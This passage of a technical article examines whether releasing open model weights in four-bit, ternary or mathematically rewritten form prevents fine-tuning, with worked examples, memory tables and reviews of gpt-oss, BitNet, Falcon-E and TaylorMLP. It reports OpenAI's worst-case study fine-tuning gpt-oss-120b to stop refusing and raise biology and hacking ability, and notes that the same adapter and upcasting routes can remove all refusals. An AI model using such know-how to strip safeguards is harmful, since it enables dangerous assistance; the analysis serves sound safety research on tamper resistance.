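To convert a block, the software finds the weight with the largest absolute value, derives the scale from it, divides every weight by the scale, and rounds each result to the nearest permitted value. To get the scale, the reference recipe that Darvish Rouhani and colleagues use takes the largest power of two that does not exceed that absolute value and divides it by 4. For the four weights above, the largest absolute value is 0.98, so the power of two is 0.5 and the scale is 0.125. The last weight, −0.98, then becomes −7.84, which is outside the permitted range, so the software stores −6. The standard allows other ways of choosing the scale, and a scale of 0.25 suits these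 four weights better.

| Original weight | Stored, scale 0.125 | Read back | Stored, scale 0.25 | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| −0.25 | −2 | −0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| −0.98 | −6 | −0.75 | −4 | −1.00 |

The largest weight shrinks by almost a quarter with the smaller scale, and the small weight 0.08 grows by half with the larger one. NVIDIA's competing format, NVFP4, reduces both errors because only 16 weights share a scale and the scale need not be a power of two. It uses 4.5 bits per weight.

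These errors can noticeably worsen a model that was not trained with them. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues converted the weights of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to MXFP4 and kept the activations at eight bits, without further training. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.5 to 11.5, and its accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 73.6 to 67.5 percent.

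### Efficiency as the motive

OpenAI said it chose the format to save memory. In MXFP4, the larger model fits on a single GPU with 80 GB, and the smaller one runs on systems with 16 GB. OpenAI did not describe the format as a protection against training, and such a purpose would contradict its marketing. On the smaller model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, OpenAI lists "Fine-tunable" among the highlights and says that users can fine-tune gpt-oss-20b on consumer hardware and gpt-oss-120b on a single server with H100s, the NVIDIA GPU on which it trained both models.

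*Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) recommends the models to developers who want to fine-tune a model and run it in their own environment. OpenAI's developer site also has a tutorial by Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall, *Fine-tuning a Multilingual Reasoner with Hugging Face*, on training the smaller model to reason in languages other than English.

In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to remove refusals or make them more harmful, and that it could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. It based its case for release on an experiment in which it simulated such an attack itself, and it did not rely on the models' low-precision format to stop attackers.

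### Upcasting to 16 bits

Before fine-tuning, most users upcast the model. The usual target is BF16, a 16-bit format with ample range and about three significant decimal digits.

MXFP4 weights can be converted to BF16 exactly, because BF16 can represent every MXFP4 value. BF16 can also hold small training updates that four bits would round away, though the conversion doesn't restore the precision already lost to rounding.

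Converting the weights from MXFP4 to BF16 increases the size of gpt-oss-20b's files from about 14 to 42 GB, and of gpt-oss-120b's from 65 to 234 GB. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) gives the memory needed to run the smaller model as 16 GB in MXFP4 and about 48 GB in BF16.

Upcasting requires no special skill. If a user's computer lacks the software for MXFP4, Hugging Face's standard library automatically unpacks the weights to BF16. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, keeps the weights in four bits, storing two values in each byte of memory, and unpacks them during the multiplication. On the many GPUs without circuits for MXFP4, it also converts the unpacked values to BF16 before multiplying.

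### The missing backward pass

The release did lack one thing that trainers needed, a backward pass for multiplying by MXFP4 weights. OpenAI supplied kernels, small programs that perform one operation on a GPU, only for the forward pass. Standard software cannot derive a backward pass from a hand-written kernel, so somebody has to write it, and nobody had done so yet.

The backward pass through a frozen matrix multiplies by its transpose, the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. This is awkward in MXFP4 because the 32 weights that share a scale are adjacent in only one direction. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues point out that transposing a matrix and then rounding it gives a different result from rounding it first, so doing both the forward and backward passes in MXFP4 requires storing two quantized versions. A trainer with enough memory can avoid the problem by upcasting the weights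 to a higher precision.

Users with small GPUs didn't have that option. Daniel and Michael Han (2025), in *Fine-tune gpt-oss with Unsloth*, explained the missing backward pass three days after the release and offered a workaround. Their company, Unsloth, makes software for training models in little memory. It replaced MXFP4 with NF4, QLoRA's four-bit format, which training software already supported. It also had to repackage the experts, because OpenAI had stored them in a form that the usual four-bit library didn't recognise. Users could then train LoRA adapters on the four-bit model as before.

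Unsloth's guide to the models, *gpt-oss*, lists the memory needed to train adapters. The table compares this with the GPU memory OpenAI specifies for running the models.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Running in MXFP4 | 16 GB | 80 GB |
| Adapter training on four-bit weights | 14 GB | 65 GB |
| Adapter training on upcast weights | 44 GB | 210 GB |

The two rows on training come from Unsloth, which sells its own method, and they describe the smallest practical setup. Its benchmark used two short texts per batch, and longer texts need more activation memory. Unsloth's figures for competing tools also vary. In its August 2025 post, it claims that every other tool needs at least 65 GB for the smaller model, but its guide gives 44 GB for adapter training in BF16. Even so, the table shows that someone who could run either model could soon train an adapter for it on similar hardware.

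The workaround converts the weights from MXFP4 to NF4, which rounds them a second time. If the largest stored value in a block is 6, for example, a weight stored as 4 becomes about 4.3. An adapter trained on the NF4 weights learns partly to correct errors that the original model doesn't have. Unsloth's figures cover memory and speed, so they don't show how much quality is lost. At first, the trained models also ran only in Unsloth's software. The company later added a step that unpacks OpenAI's original MXFP4 weights to 16 bits while merging the adapter into them, so other programs can run the result.

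Organisations with a server could fine-tune the larger model using ordinary tools. Databricks' *Fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model using distributed training* works through an example of adapter training on eight H100 GPUs, which together have 640 GB of memory.

The low-precision format itself added little to the difficulty of training adapters on these models. If OpenAI had released them in BF16, users would have had to download three to four times as much data. Adapter training in BF16 would still have taken 44 or 210 GB of memory, depending on the model, and people with less memory would still have rounded the weights to NF4 and needed about 14 or 65 GB. For these routes, the locking factor as Sakamoto and colleagues define it is close to 1. Users lost some time while programmers added the missing software support, but the delay did not affect later users.

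### Quantization-aware training

A fine-tuned gpt-oss model in BF16 needs more memory than one in MXFP4, so its owner will often want to convert it back. Rounding the finished weights, known as post-training quantization, can erase part of the training, as it did with merged QLoRA adapters. Quantization-aware training lets the model adjust to the rounding first. In each forward pass, the software rounds the weights to values that MXFP4 permits, and training reduces the model's error with those rounded weights. This is called fake quantization because the rounded values stay in a 16-bit format during training.

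For the backward pass, the software uses the straight-through estimator, which treats rounding as if it had slope one. It computes the gradient for the rounded weight and applies it unchanged to the master weight.

The effect is easiest to follow with a single weight. The master weight starts at 0.5. With a scale of 0.125, the next permitted value above it is 0.75, and the boundary between the two is 0.625. The input is 2 and the target is 1.42, so the ideal weight is 0.71. The first steps, with a learning rate of 0.05, are as follows.

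| Step | Master weight | Rounded weight | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.68 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.68 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.75 | 1.50 | +0.32 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.75 | 1.50 | +0.32 |

The first update changes the master weight but not the output. The second pushes the master weight over the rounding boundary, so the rounded weight jumps from 0.5 to 0.75 and the squared error falls from 0.176 to 0.006. Without a master copy, each update would have started again from 0.5 and the weight would never have changed.

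The example also shows a weakness of the method. The output is now slightly too high, so the slope pulls the master weight down. At step 6 the master weight reaches 0.620 and the rounded weight falls back to 0.50. The rounded weight will keep switching between the two values because neither is exactly right. In a real layer, thousands of other weights can compensate, and a low learning rate makes the switches rarer.

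### NVIDIA's measurements on gpt-oss-20b

NVIDIA engineers published a complete workflow for gpt-oss in the weeks after its release. In NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training*, it runs as follows:

1. Upcast the MXFP4 weights to BF16.
2. Fine-tune the model in BF16 on examples of the desired behaviour.
3. Insert the rounding step into the forward pass of the expert layers.
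4. Continue training with a small learning rate, such as 0.00001.
5. Convert the result to MXFP4 and run it like the original.

The engineers upcast first because they did not consider training directly in MXFP4 stable enough for gpt-oss. They tested the workflow on the smaller model with two tasks. One was to reason in languages other than English, and the other was to stop refusing harmless requests, using Amazon's FalseReject dataset. The same company's engineers reported the detailed results in *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), on the blog of LMSYS, an organisation that develops open-source software for running models. The figures are the percentage of test items that the model passed.

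| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning in other languages | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| As released, MXFP4 | 16 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned in BF16 | 99 | 98 |
| Fine-tuned in BF16, then rounded to MXFP4 | 89 | 59 |
| Fine-tuned in BF16, then quantization-aware training | 100 | 97 |

The released four-bit weights were an adequate starting point for both tasks. Simply rounding the weights after fine-tuning kept most of the gain on the language task but less than half of the gain on the refusal task, and quantization-aware training recovered nearly all of it. When asked for five ways to make fire, the original model refused, and the fine-tuned one suggested matches and lighters.

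The refusal task is the more interesting one here because reducing excessive refusals is technically similar to removing all refusals. The dataset determines which of the two happens, and the four-bit format prevents neither. An attacker with enough memory could also skip the last three steps, which keep the fine-tuned model small, and run the BF16 version.

The evidence comes only from NVIDIA, which sells GPUs and has a competing four-bit format, NVFP4. The two posts report slightly different results, with the NVIDIA post giving 98 percent on both tasks for the final version. They also disagree on whether to fine-tune in BF16 before adding the rounding. The LMSYS post calls this step optional, but the NVIDIA post reports that skipping it lowers accuracy. Neither post reports how many GPU-hours the additional training took. NVIDIA also found that using NVFP4 instead of MXFP4 lowered the error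 on held-out examples by 2 to 3 percent.

NVIDIA's results look better than those of Kumar and colleagues, who found that the straight-through estimator performed poorly when they introduced rounding in the middle of reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3. This is probably because the NVIDIA engineers finished most of the learning in BF16 before they introduced rounding, and because gpt-oss had already adapted to MXFP4 during OpenAI's training. The engineers used only supervised training, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a rounded gpt-oss would respond to reinforcement learning.

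Other experiments also show that a model can adapt to MXFP4 if it trains with the rounding. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues converted both the weights and activations of ResNet-50, an older image classifier, to MXFP4. Its accuracy fell from 77.4 to 42.4 percent, then recovered to 74.9 percent after brief further training with rounding in the forward pass.

### OpenAI's own attack on gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of how dangerous its larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become in the hands of a capable attacker. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and up to several million dollars for GPU time, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b further by reinforcement learning, using the same software that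 OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities remained intact. In the second stage, the team trained one version to do as well as possible on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on computer security, with a terminal and 264 exercises from hacking competitions. This training was agentic, meaning that the model took several steps and used tools between them.

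The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. The team compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It matched or beat the best open-weight models of the time on most tests, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public.

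The security training achieved much less. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. Without hints, all the models failed in simulated networks that require a long chain of steps. Wallace and colleagues suggest two reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or tools, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on those skills.

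These results cover one organisation's attempt with limited data. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison probably understates what those models could do. They also say more elaborate tools or further pretraining might have produced a stronger attacker. Three outside groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations.

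It is unclear whether Wallace and colleagues used the same weights that the public received. They started from a "near-final checkpoint", a version saved shortly before the end of training, and don't state its number format. Since they worked inside OpenAI with its own software, they may well have had master weights in higher precision. This matters little for the purpose of their study, because an attack that starts from a higher-precision copy should be at least as effective as one that starts from the published files. But it means the study cannot show how much MXFP4 would have slowed an outsider. NVIDIA's experiments started from the released files and come closer to answering that question, though for much simpler tasks.

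Wallace and colleagues expect that small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" threshold, and that developers will probably need methods that prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, among other approaches. OpenAI had therefore considered such methods and did not regard its four-bit release as one. Other researchers have since tried deliberately locking gpt-oss-20b against fine-tuning.

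### Earlier releases: miqu and Grok-1

In two earlier cases, a model's precise weights never became public. One was miqu, a model with 70 billion weights that an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024. The files came only in versions compressed for home computers, and the best had between five and six bits per weight. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older Mistral model. Volunteers soon converted the best file to 16 bits, and others fine-tuned that copy and published the result as Senku-70B. Since the leak was an accident, nobody had designed the files to resist training. But the case shows that people could convert low-precision weights to 16 bits and fine-tune them without the developer's help, as gpt-oss users later did.

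In March 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion weights, in eight-bit precision. Eight bits preserve much more detail than four. With evenly spaced values and a largest weight of 0.98, a weight of 0.53 is rounded to 0.532 in eight bits and to 0.56 in four. The model's size was probably a greater obstacle to further training than the rounding, because the weights alone nearly fill four 80 GB GPUs.

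## Ternary models, whose trainable weights are a separate file

The four-bit format of gpt-oss gives each weight 15 possible values. In a ternary model, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, multiplied by a scale shared across the layer. Three possible values take log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits to store, which is how BitNet b1.58, Microsoft's family of ternary models, got its name. If low precision alone can prevent training, it should prevent it in ternary models.

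Rounding the weights of an ordinary finished model this coarsely greatly lowers its accuracy. In *Low-Rank Ternary Adaptation for Fine-Tuning Transformers* (Manolache, Li and van Gemert, 2026), it cut the average score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on nine language tests from 60.0 to 31.9 percent. BitNet's developers therefore apply the rounding from the start of training. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) introduced BitNet b1.58 and compared it with ordinary models of the same size. At 3 billion weights, the ternary model averaged 50.2 percent on a set of tests and the ordinary one 49.7.

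### Why training needs master weights

*TerMeZO* (Sifaou, Katti and colleagues, 2026) gives the rounding rule for BitNet models. The scale is the average absolute value of a layer's weights, and the threshold is half the scale. A weight above the threshold becomes 1, a weight below minus the threshold becomes −1, and anything in between becomes 0. For the four weights from the earlier examples, the scale is 0.46 and the threshold is 0.23.

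| Master weight | Ternary value | Read back as | Master weight after one step | New ternary value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.560 | 1 |
| −0.25 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.190 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| −0.98 | −1 | −0.46 | −1.010 | −1 |

With the inputs 1, 2, 0 and −1, the ternary layer's output is 0.46 − 0.92 + 0 + 0.46 = 0. The target is 1.51, so the slopes are −3.02, −6.04, 0 and 3.02, and the trainer subtracts one hundredth of each.

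If the trainer applies this step to the rounded weights themselves, they move from 0.46, −0.46, 0 and −0.46 to 0.490, −0.400, 0 and −0.490. The largest of these moves is 0.06, and a weight has to move by 0.23 before its ternary value changes. All four weights therefore round back to their previous values, as they did in the four-bit example.

Master weights avoid this because they accumulate small changes, as in the gpt-oss example. The last two columns of the table show the same step with the straight-through estimator. The second weight was close to the threshold, so moving it from −0.25 to −0.190 in one step changes its ternary value from −1 to 0. This raises the output from 0 to 0.92 and reduces the squared error from 2.28 to 0.35. The first and last weights also move, but this doesn't affect the output yet.

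A developer could publish only the ternary values and the scales. Anyone could then run the model at full quality, but the exact values of the master weights would remain private.

### The files Microsoft and TII published

Microsoft trained BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has about 2 billion weights, on 4 trillion tokens and released it in April 2025. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three sets of weights: packed ternary weights "used for inference only", master weights in BF16 "used for training only", and a version for Microsoft's own inference program, bitnet.cpp. The model's Hugging Face page, Microsoft's *bitnet-b1.58-2B-4T*, divides them the same way. The 2 billion weights take about 4 GB in BF16, while the ternary layers need 0.4 GB in memory.

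The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi followed in May 2025 with Falcon-E, also called Falcon-Edge, in versions with 1 and 3 billion weights. According to TII's *Falcon-Edge* (2025), earlier BitNet releases other than Microsoft's had included only the final ternary model, which made them "usable only for inference". TII published the master weights, which it calls pre-quantized, so that others could fine-tune the models or continue their pretraining.

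| Contents of the file | BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Falcon-E | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed ternary weights | Main version and GGUF version | BitNet version | Running the model |
| Master weights in 16 bits | "bf16" version | "prequantized" version | Training |
| Ternary values times their scale, in 16 bits | None | "bfloat16" version | Running the model in ordinary software |

The names are easy to confuse, because BF16 and bfloat16 are the same number format. Microsoft's BF16 file contains the master weights, and TII's bfloat16 file contains the ternary model in a larger format. Anyone could produce TII's file from the packed file by multiplying each ternary value by its scale.

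Training reduces the error of the rounded weights, so the master weights are only useful together with the rounding step. TII warns that a user who generates text from them without rounding will get gibberish. The master weights are therefore not a better version of the model, and withholding them wouldn't make the public model less capable.

Both developers published the master weights, and neither treated ternary storage as a protection. Some newer releases don't include master weights. PrismML, a company that specialises in very small models, announced ternary models with 8, 4 and 1.7 billion weights in *Introducing Ternary Bonsai* (2026). It promotes them for their size and speed and appears to have published no master weights. PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-8B* is a 16-bit file, but it contains the ternary model unpacked for standard software. Hugging Face nevertheless lists two adapters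 and eight fine-tuned models built on this file, though nobody seems to have measured how good they are.

When a ternary model was made from an ordinary one, a trainer could more simply get around the missing file by fine-tuning the ordinary model, if its larger size is acceptable. The larger model in PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, for example, derives from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

### LowRA: adapters below two bits

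Someone who has only the packed file can still freeze the ternary weights and train an adapter, as in QLoRA.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford (2025) were the first to report adapter training below two bits per weight, in *LowRA*. They gave each row of a weight matrix one, two or four bits, depending on how much rounding would distort that row, so the average could be 1.75 or 1.15 bits. They also chose the rounding thresholds to fit the distribution of the weights. The figures below compare LowRA with QLoRA and with LoftQ, another method for low-bit adapter training. They are perplexities on Wikipedia text after training, and lower is better.

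| Average bits per weight | QLoRA, Llama-2-7B | LoftQ, Llama-2-7B | LowRA, Llama-2-7B | LowRA, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.22 | 5.26 | 5.25 | 4.79 |
| 2 | 9.17 | 8.63 | 6.60 | 5.79 |
| 1.9 | – | – | 7.13 | 6.16 |
| 1.8 | – | – | 7.50 | 6.48 |
| 1.75 | – | – | 7.76 | 6.65 |

Training still works at 1.75 bits, but the result is clearly worse than at four bits. Zhou and colleagues also trained LLaMA-30B at 1.25 and 1.15 bits, reaching perplexities of 7.46 and 8.00. They conclude that this does not significantly sacrifice accuracy, but they list no four-bit score for this model, and the 7-billion-weight results suggest a real loss. They estimate that training the 30-billion-weight model takes about 45 percent less memory than at four bits, so it fits on a single 16 GB card.

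These numbers probably overstate what an outsider could do. LowRA starts its adapter from an approximation of the difference between the original and the rounded weights, so it needs the original weights, which a holder of the packed file doesn't have. QLoRA's column is a better guide to what an outsider could do with a model that its developer rounded in the ordinary way, because QLoRA starts its adapter from zero. At two bits QLoRA did badly, and on one summarisation task with a smaller model the training did not converge.

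This should affect a natively ternary model less, because the model has only ever run on rounded weights. An outsider's adapter starts from the complete model and has no rounding damage to repair.

### Adapters for natively ternary models

TII's software for fine-tuning Falcon-E supported only full training of the master weights, and TII described adapters for BitNet models as an open research question. *1.58-bit Finetuning*, from the documentation for the widely used training program Axolotl, likewise limits the method to models with published master weights and rules out LoRA. These limits apply to those two programs, though. Standard tools treat a ternary model in 16-bit format, such as TII's "bfloat16" version, as an ordinary model and can attach ordinary adapters to it.

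*LoRA Fine-Tuning BitNet b1.58 LLMs on Heterogeneous Edge GPUs via QVAC Fabric* (March 2026), from the cryptocurrency company Tether, presents software that trains adapters for models with packed ternary weights. Those weights stay frozen, and the phone's GPU unpacks them as needed. With about 300 biomedical questions as training data, tuning a model with 1 billion weights took 78 minutes on a Samsung S25 and 105 minutes on an iPhone 16. The iPhone could also train an adapter for a model with 13 billion weights. Tether reports times and memory use, but not the accuracy of the tuned models.

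Packing the weights less tightly made training much faster. On a Google Pixel 9, one pass through the data with a 2.7-billion-weight model took 1,570 minutes at 1.69 bits per weight and 304 minutes at 2.06 bits. Releasing only the slower format would not prevent training, however, because anyone can convert the ternary values to the faster one without loss.

*BitROM* (2025) describes a chip that stores a ternary model in read-only memory, so the weights cannot be changed after manufacture. It reports that adding rank-16 adapters to three of the layers in each block still improved BitNet's performance on several tasks, while increasing the number of operations in those layers by 0.7 percent.

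Manolache and colleagues provide the best measurements of the merging problem, which QLoRA also has. Their ternary image classifier reached 85.3 percent accuracy with a separate 16-bit adapter, but merging the adapter into the weights and rounding the result reduced this to 78.9 percent. Their own adapter multiplies each ternary weight by 1, 0 or −1, which keeps the weight, sets it to zero or flips its sign. For example, multiplying the ternary values 1, −1, 0 and −1 by 1, 0, 1 and 1 gives 1, 0, 0 and −1, the same change that the training step on the master weights produced above.

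Storing one multiplier per weight would take as much space as the layer, so the method builds the multipliers from two small grids. It copies the second grid once for each entry in the first and multiplies each copy by that entry. A layer of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, about 4.2 million, needs only a 32 by 32 grid and a 64 by 64 grid, which together hold 5,120 numbers. The trainer keeps higher-precision master copies of these small grids and doesn't need a master copy of the layer.

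Manolache and colleagues trained such adapters on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The figures are the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| Falcon-E 1B | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Falcon-E 3B | 65.4 | 66.4 |

The gains are small, and the last could be due to chance, since the test has only about 1,300 questions. The design also can't change weights that are zero, because zero multiplied by anything remains zero. These made up 47 percent of the weights in the tested ternary version of Llama-3.2-1B. An additive adapter doesn't have this limit. In the image classifier, the separate adapter came within 0.4 points of training all the weights, which reached 85.7 percent.

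### Starting new master weights

An outsider who wants to train every weight can also make new master weights from the ternary ones. In the example, a quarter of the weights are zero. If each nonzero weight keeps its sign and starts at a magnitude of 0.46 / 0.75 = 0.613, the average absolute value is again 0.46, and the rounding rule reproduces the published layer exactly. Training can then proceed as usual, but the second weight now starts at −0.613 instead of −0.25, so it takes seven steps of the same size to cross the threshold instead of one.

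The number seven doesn't apply generally, since the trainer can choose a larger learning rate, which ternary training needs anyway. Ma and colleagues found that their model benefited from a higher learning rate and more passes through the data than ordinary models of similar size. The developer of *ternary QAT*, a small software package, recommends rates 10 to 50 times higher than in standard fine-tuning. These demands apply to everyone who trains a ternary model, with or without the master weights.

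Withholding the master weights removes information about which weights were close to changing. In the original file, a weight of −0.25 is 0.02 from the threshold and one of −0.98 is 0.75 away, but the packed file stores both as −1. Sifaou and colleagues used this information to train only the weights closest to a threshold. They matched or exceeded the results of training all the weights with the same gradient-free method, and used less memory. They also found that the weights closest to a threshold had the largest gradients. In rebuilt master weights, all nonzero weights in a layer are equally far from the threshold, so their method would at first have no basis for choosing among them.

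A trainer can also leave the ternary weights alone and train the other parts of the model. BitNet and Falcon-E keep their embeddings (the table that converts tokens into numbers), normalization layers and output layer in full precision. The 3-billion-weight Falcon-E has about 4.4 full-precision numbers for every 100 ternary weights. Sifaou and colleagues also discuss a method that trains only the scales. They consider it effective when the model already has the necessary knowledge, but too restrictive for harder tasks that require new knowledge. Removing refusals is probably an easier task, since the model already contains the information it refuses to give. PrismML's Bonsai 2 models leave fewer full-precision parts to train, because their embeddings and output layer are also ternary.

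### The remaining difficulty

Withholding the master weights of a natively ternary model does not make it harder to train an adapter, because a trainer who had them would round them before freezing them anyway, as with QLoRA. The locking factor is therefore 1 for any performance that an adapter can reach.

The missing file could matter for full training, but no one appears to have measured how much. A fairly cheap experiment would be to fine-tune BitNet b1.58 2B4T once from Microsoft's master weights and once from master weights rebuilt from the packed file, then compare the GPU-hours needed to reach the same score. Both files are public. The result would depend on the task, because rebuilt weights may be good enough for a change of style but inadequate for months of further pretraining.

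## TaylorMLP and SpecDef: rewriting the weights and keeping the output

Low precision does little to stop adapter training, because an adapter only needs the numbers the model runs on, which are in the published file. A developer can also publish full-precision weights that differ from the trained ones but give the same output. TaylorMLP (2024) rewrites weights this way to hide the originals, and SpecDef (2026) does it to make further training unstable.

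### Weight symmetry

Many different sets of weights make a network compute exactly the same function. Researchers call a change from one such set to another a weight symmetry. The simplest example involves ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive number a,

ReLU(a × z) = a × ReLU(z)

A developer can therefore divide one layer's weights W₁ by a and multiply the next layer's weights W₂ by a without changing the output for any input x:

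(a × W₂) × ReLU((W₁ / a) × x) = W₂ × ReLU(W₁ × x)

Rewriting the weights does change training. We can put a ReLU between the two weights from the locking example, 0.5 and 2, and choose a = 100. The input is 1, the target is 1.5 and the learning rate is 0.01.

| | Original pair | Rescaled pair |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Second weight | 2 | 200 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Slope for the first weight | −2 | −200 |
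| Slope for the second weight | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| First weight after one step | 0.52 | 2.005 |
| Second weight after one step | 2.005 | 200.00005 |
| Output after one step | 1.04 | 401 |

The original pair moves slightly closer to the target, while the rescaled pair overshoots it by almost 400. The next step makes the first weight a large negative number. ReLU then outputs zero and has a gradient of zero, so training stops permanently.

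A much smaller learning rate avoids the overshoot. At 0.00001, the first rescaled weight rises from 0.005 to 0.007 and the output from 1 to 1.4, while the second weight changes by only 0.00000005. With two weights, changing the first is enough, but in a real layer both matrices usually have to change.

The underlying quantity is curvature, or how quickly a slope changes as a weight moves. Training must take small steps where curvature is high, but those steps are useless where it is low. For a problem with two matrices, Sakamoto and colleagues proved that the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature grows at least as fast as the fourth power of a, which is a factor of 100 million for a = 100.

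They then trained two 64 by 64 matrices with a = 100. Plain gradient descent diverged at the two larger of three learning rates, and at the smallest it got stuck at an error orders of magnitude above that of the balanced matrices. Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients, converged at all three rates, though more slowly. Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative, so the trick would be weak even against someone unaware of it.

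As in the locking example, someone who knows the trick can undo it, since the formula that created the imbalance also removes it. Developers can use more complicated symmetries. Where two matrices follow each other with no activation function in between, for example, a developer can insert any invertible matrix A and its inverse:

(W₂ × A⁻¹) × (A × W₁) = W₂ × W₁

But the product on the right doesn't depend on A, so a user can compute it and split it again in a standard way. Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that an informed user can reverse every known symmetry with negligible effort.

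### TaylorMLP

In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) tried to publish a language model with some of its weights made unrecognisable. They wanted to let people test a model on private data without sending the data to the developer. Anyone who then wanted to use the model on a large scale would have to apply for the original weights and accept a contract.

Their method, TaylorMLP, changes the part of each layer called the MLP, or multilayer perceptron. This part multiplies its input x by a matrix V, adds an offset b, applies an activation function (Act), multiplies by a second matrix W and adds another offset c:

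output = W × Act(z + b) + c, where z = V × x

The activation function is a smooth curve, and a Taylor series can approximate a smooth curve near a chosen point z₀ by a sum of powers of the distance from that point. The developer calculates the coefficients Θ (theta) in advance and multiplies W into them:

output ≈ Θ₀ + Θ₁ × (z − z₀) + Θ₂ × (z − z₀)² + … up to the power N

Θₙ = W × (n-th derivative of Act at z₀ + b) / n!

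The offset c goes into Θ₀. The release contains V, z₀ and the coefficients, but not W, b or c.

For example, let W = 2, b = 0.5, c = 0 and z₀ = 0.5, and let the activation function be SiLU, which many language models use. The first four coefficients are about 1.462, 1.855, 0.302 and −0.103. If z is 0.8, the distance from z₀ is 0.3. The first coefficient alone gives 1.462, and adding the next three terms one by one gives 2.019, 2.046 and 2.043. The original formula also gives 2.043.

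The approximation gets worse as z moves away from z₀. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a large text collection through the model, recorded the range of each element of z and set each element of z₀ to the middle of its range. They converted only the columns of W whose inputs varied least and left all other weights unchanged. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, they converted 10,000 of the 14,336 columns in each layer, or 1.31 billion weights in total.

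The number of terms determines both accuracy and speed. Accuracy below is the average over four sets of test questions, in percent, and time per token is given as a multiple of the original model's.

| Highest power N | Llama-3-8B, time | Llama-3-8B, accuracy | Mistral-7B, time | Mistral-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 44.0 | 1 | 46.1 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 20.7 | 1.2 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 43.4 | 2.3 | 44.8 |
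| 4 | 4.3 | 44.0 | 4.0 | 45.2 |
| 8 | 10.5 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 46.0 |

A fully accurate TaylorMLP release was thus about four to nine times slower than the original. Wang and colleagues present the slowdown as a benefit because it discourages large-scale unauthorised use. It also means that TaylorMLP isn't model locking in the sense used so far, since a locked model should need about the same compute to run as the original. The formula also implies a much larger file. With N = 8, each hidden weight becomes nine coefficients, which turns 1.31 billion numbers into almost 12 billion.

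The experience with QLoRA suggests that TaylorMLP does not prevent fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues claim it does. They write that LoRA needs the original weights, which the release omits. But an adapter needs a frozen layer that software can run and differentiate, and a sum of powers is easy to differentiate. In the example above, the slope of the output with respect to z is 2.009 for both the four published coefficients and the original formula. The adapter would train more slowly because the forward pass is slower, but nothing in the method blocks it. Wang and colleagues report no experiment with adapters on a protected model.

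They instead tested a harder route, replacing the hidden weights with random numbers, as an unauthorised user might, and training the model on the four question sets for ten passes. Mistral-7B's average accuracy was 7.8 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-choice questions, so the model was broken. They also tried to rebuild the missing weights of Llama-3-8B by distillation, using the original's outputs on 35,600 web texts. The rebuilt model had a perplexity above 250, compared with 12.7 for the original, and answered a test prompt by repeating one meaningless word.

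These experiments show that learning a billion weights from scratch with little data is hard. A real adversary would start from the published coefficients, which the experiments never used.

### Security definitions for weight release

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that TaylorMLP and similar methods came with informal security claims that nobody could check. They defined three security games, a tool borrowed from cryptography. Each game is an imaginary contest between a developer and an adversary, and a scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than by chance.

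| Property | What the adversary receives | How the adversary wins |
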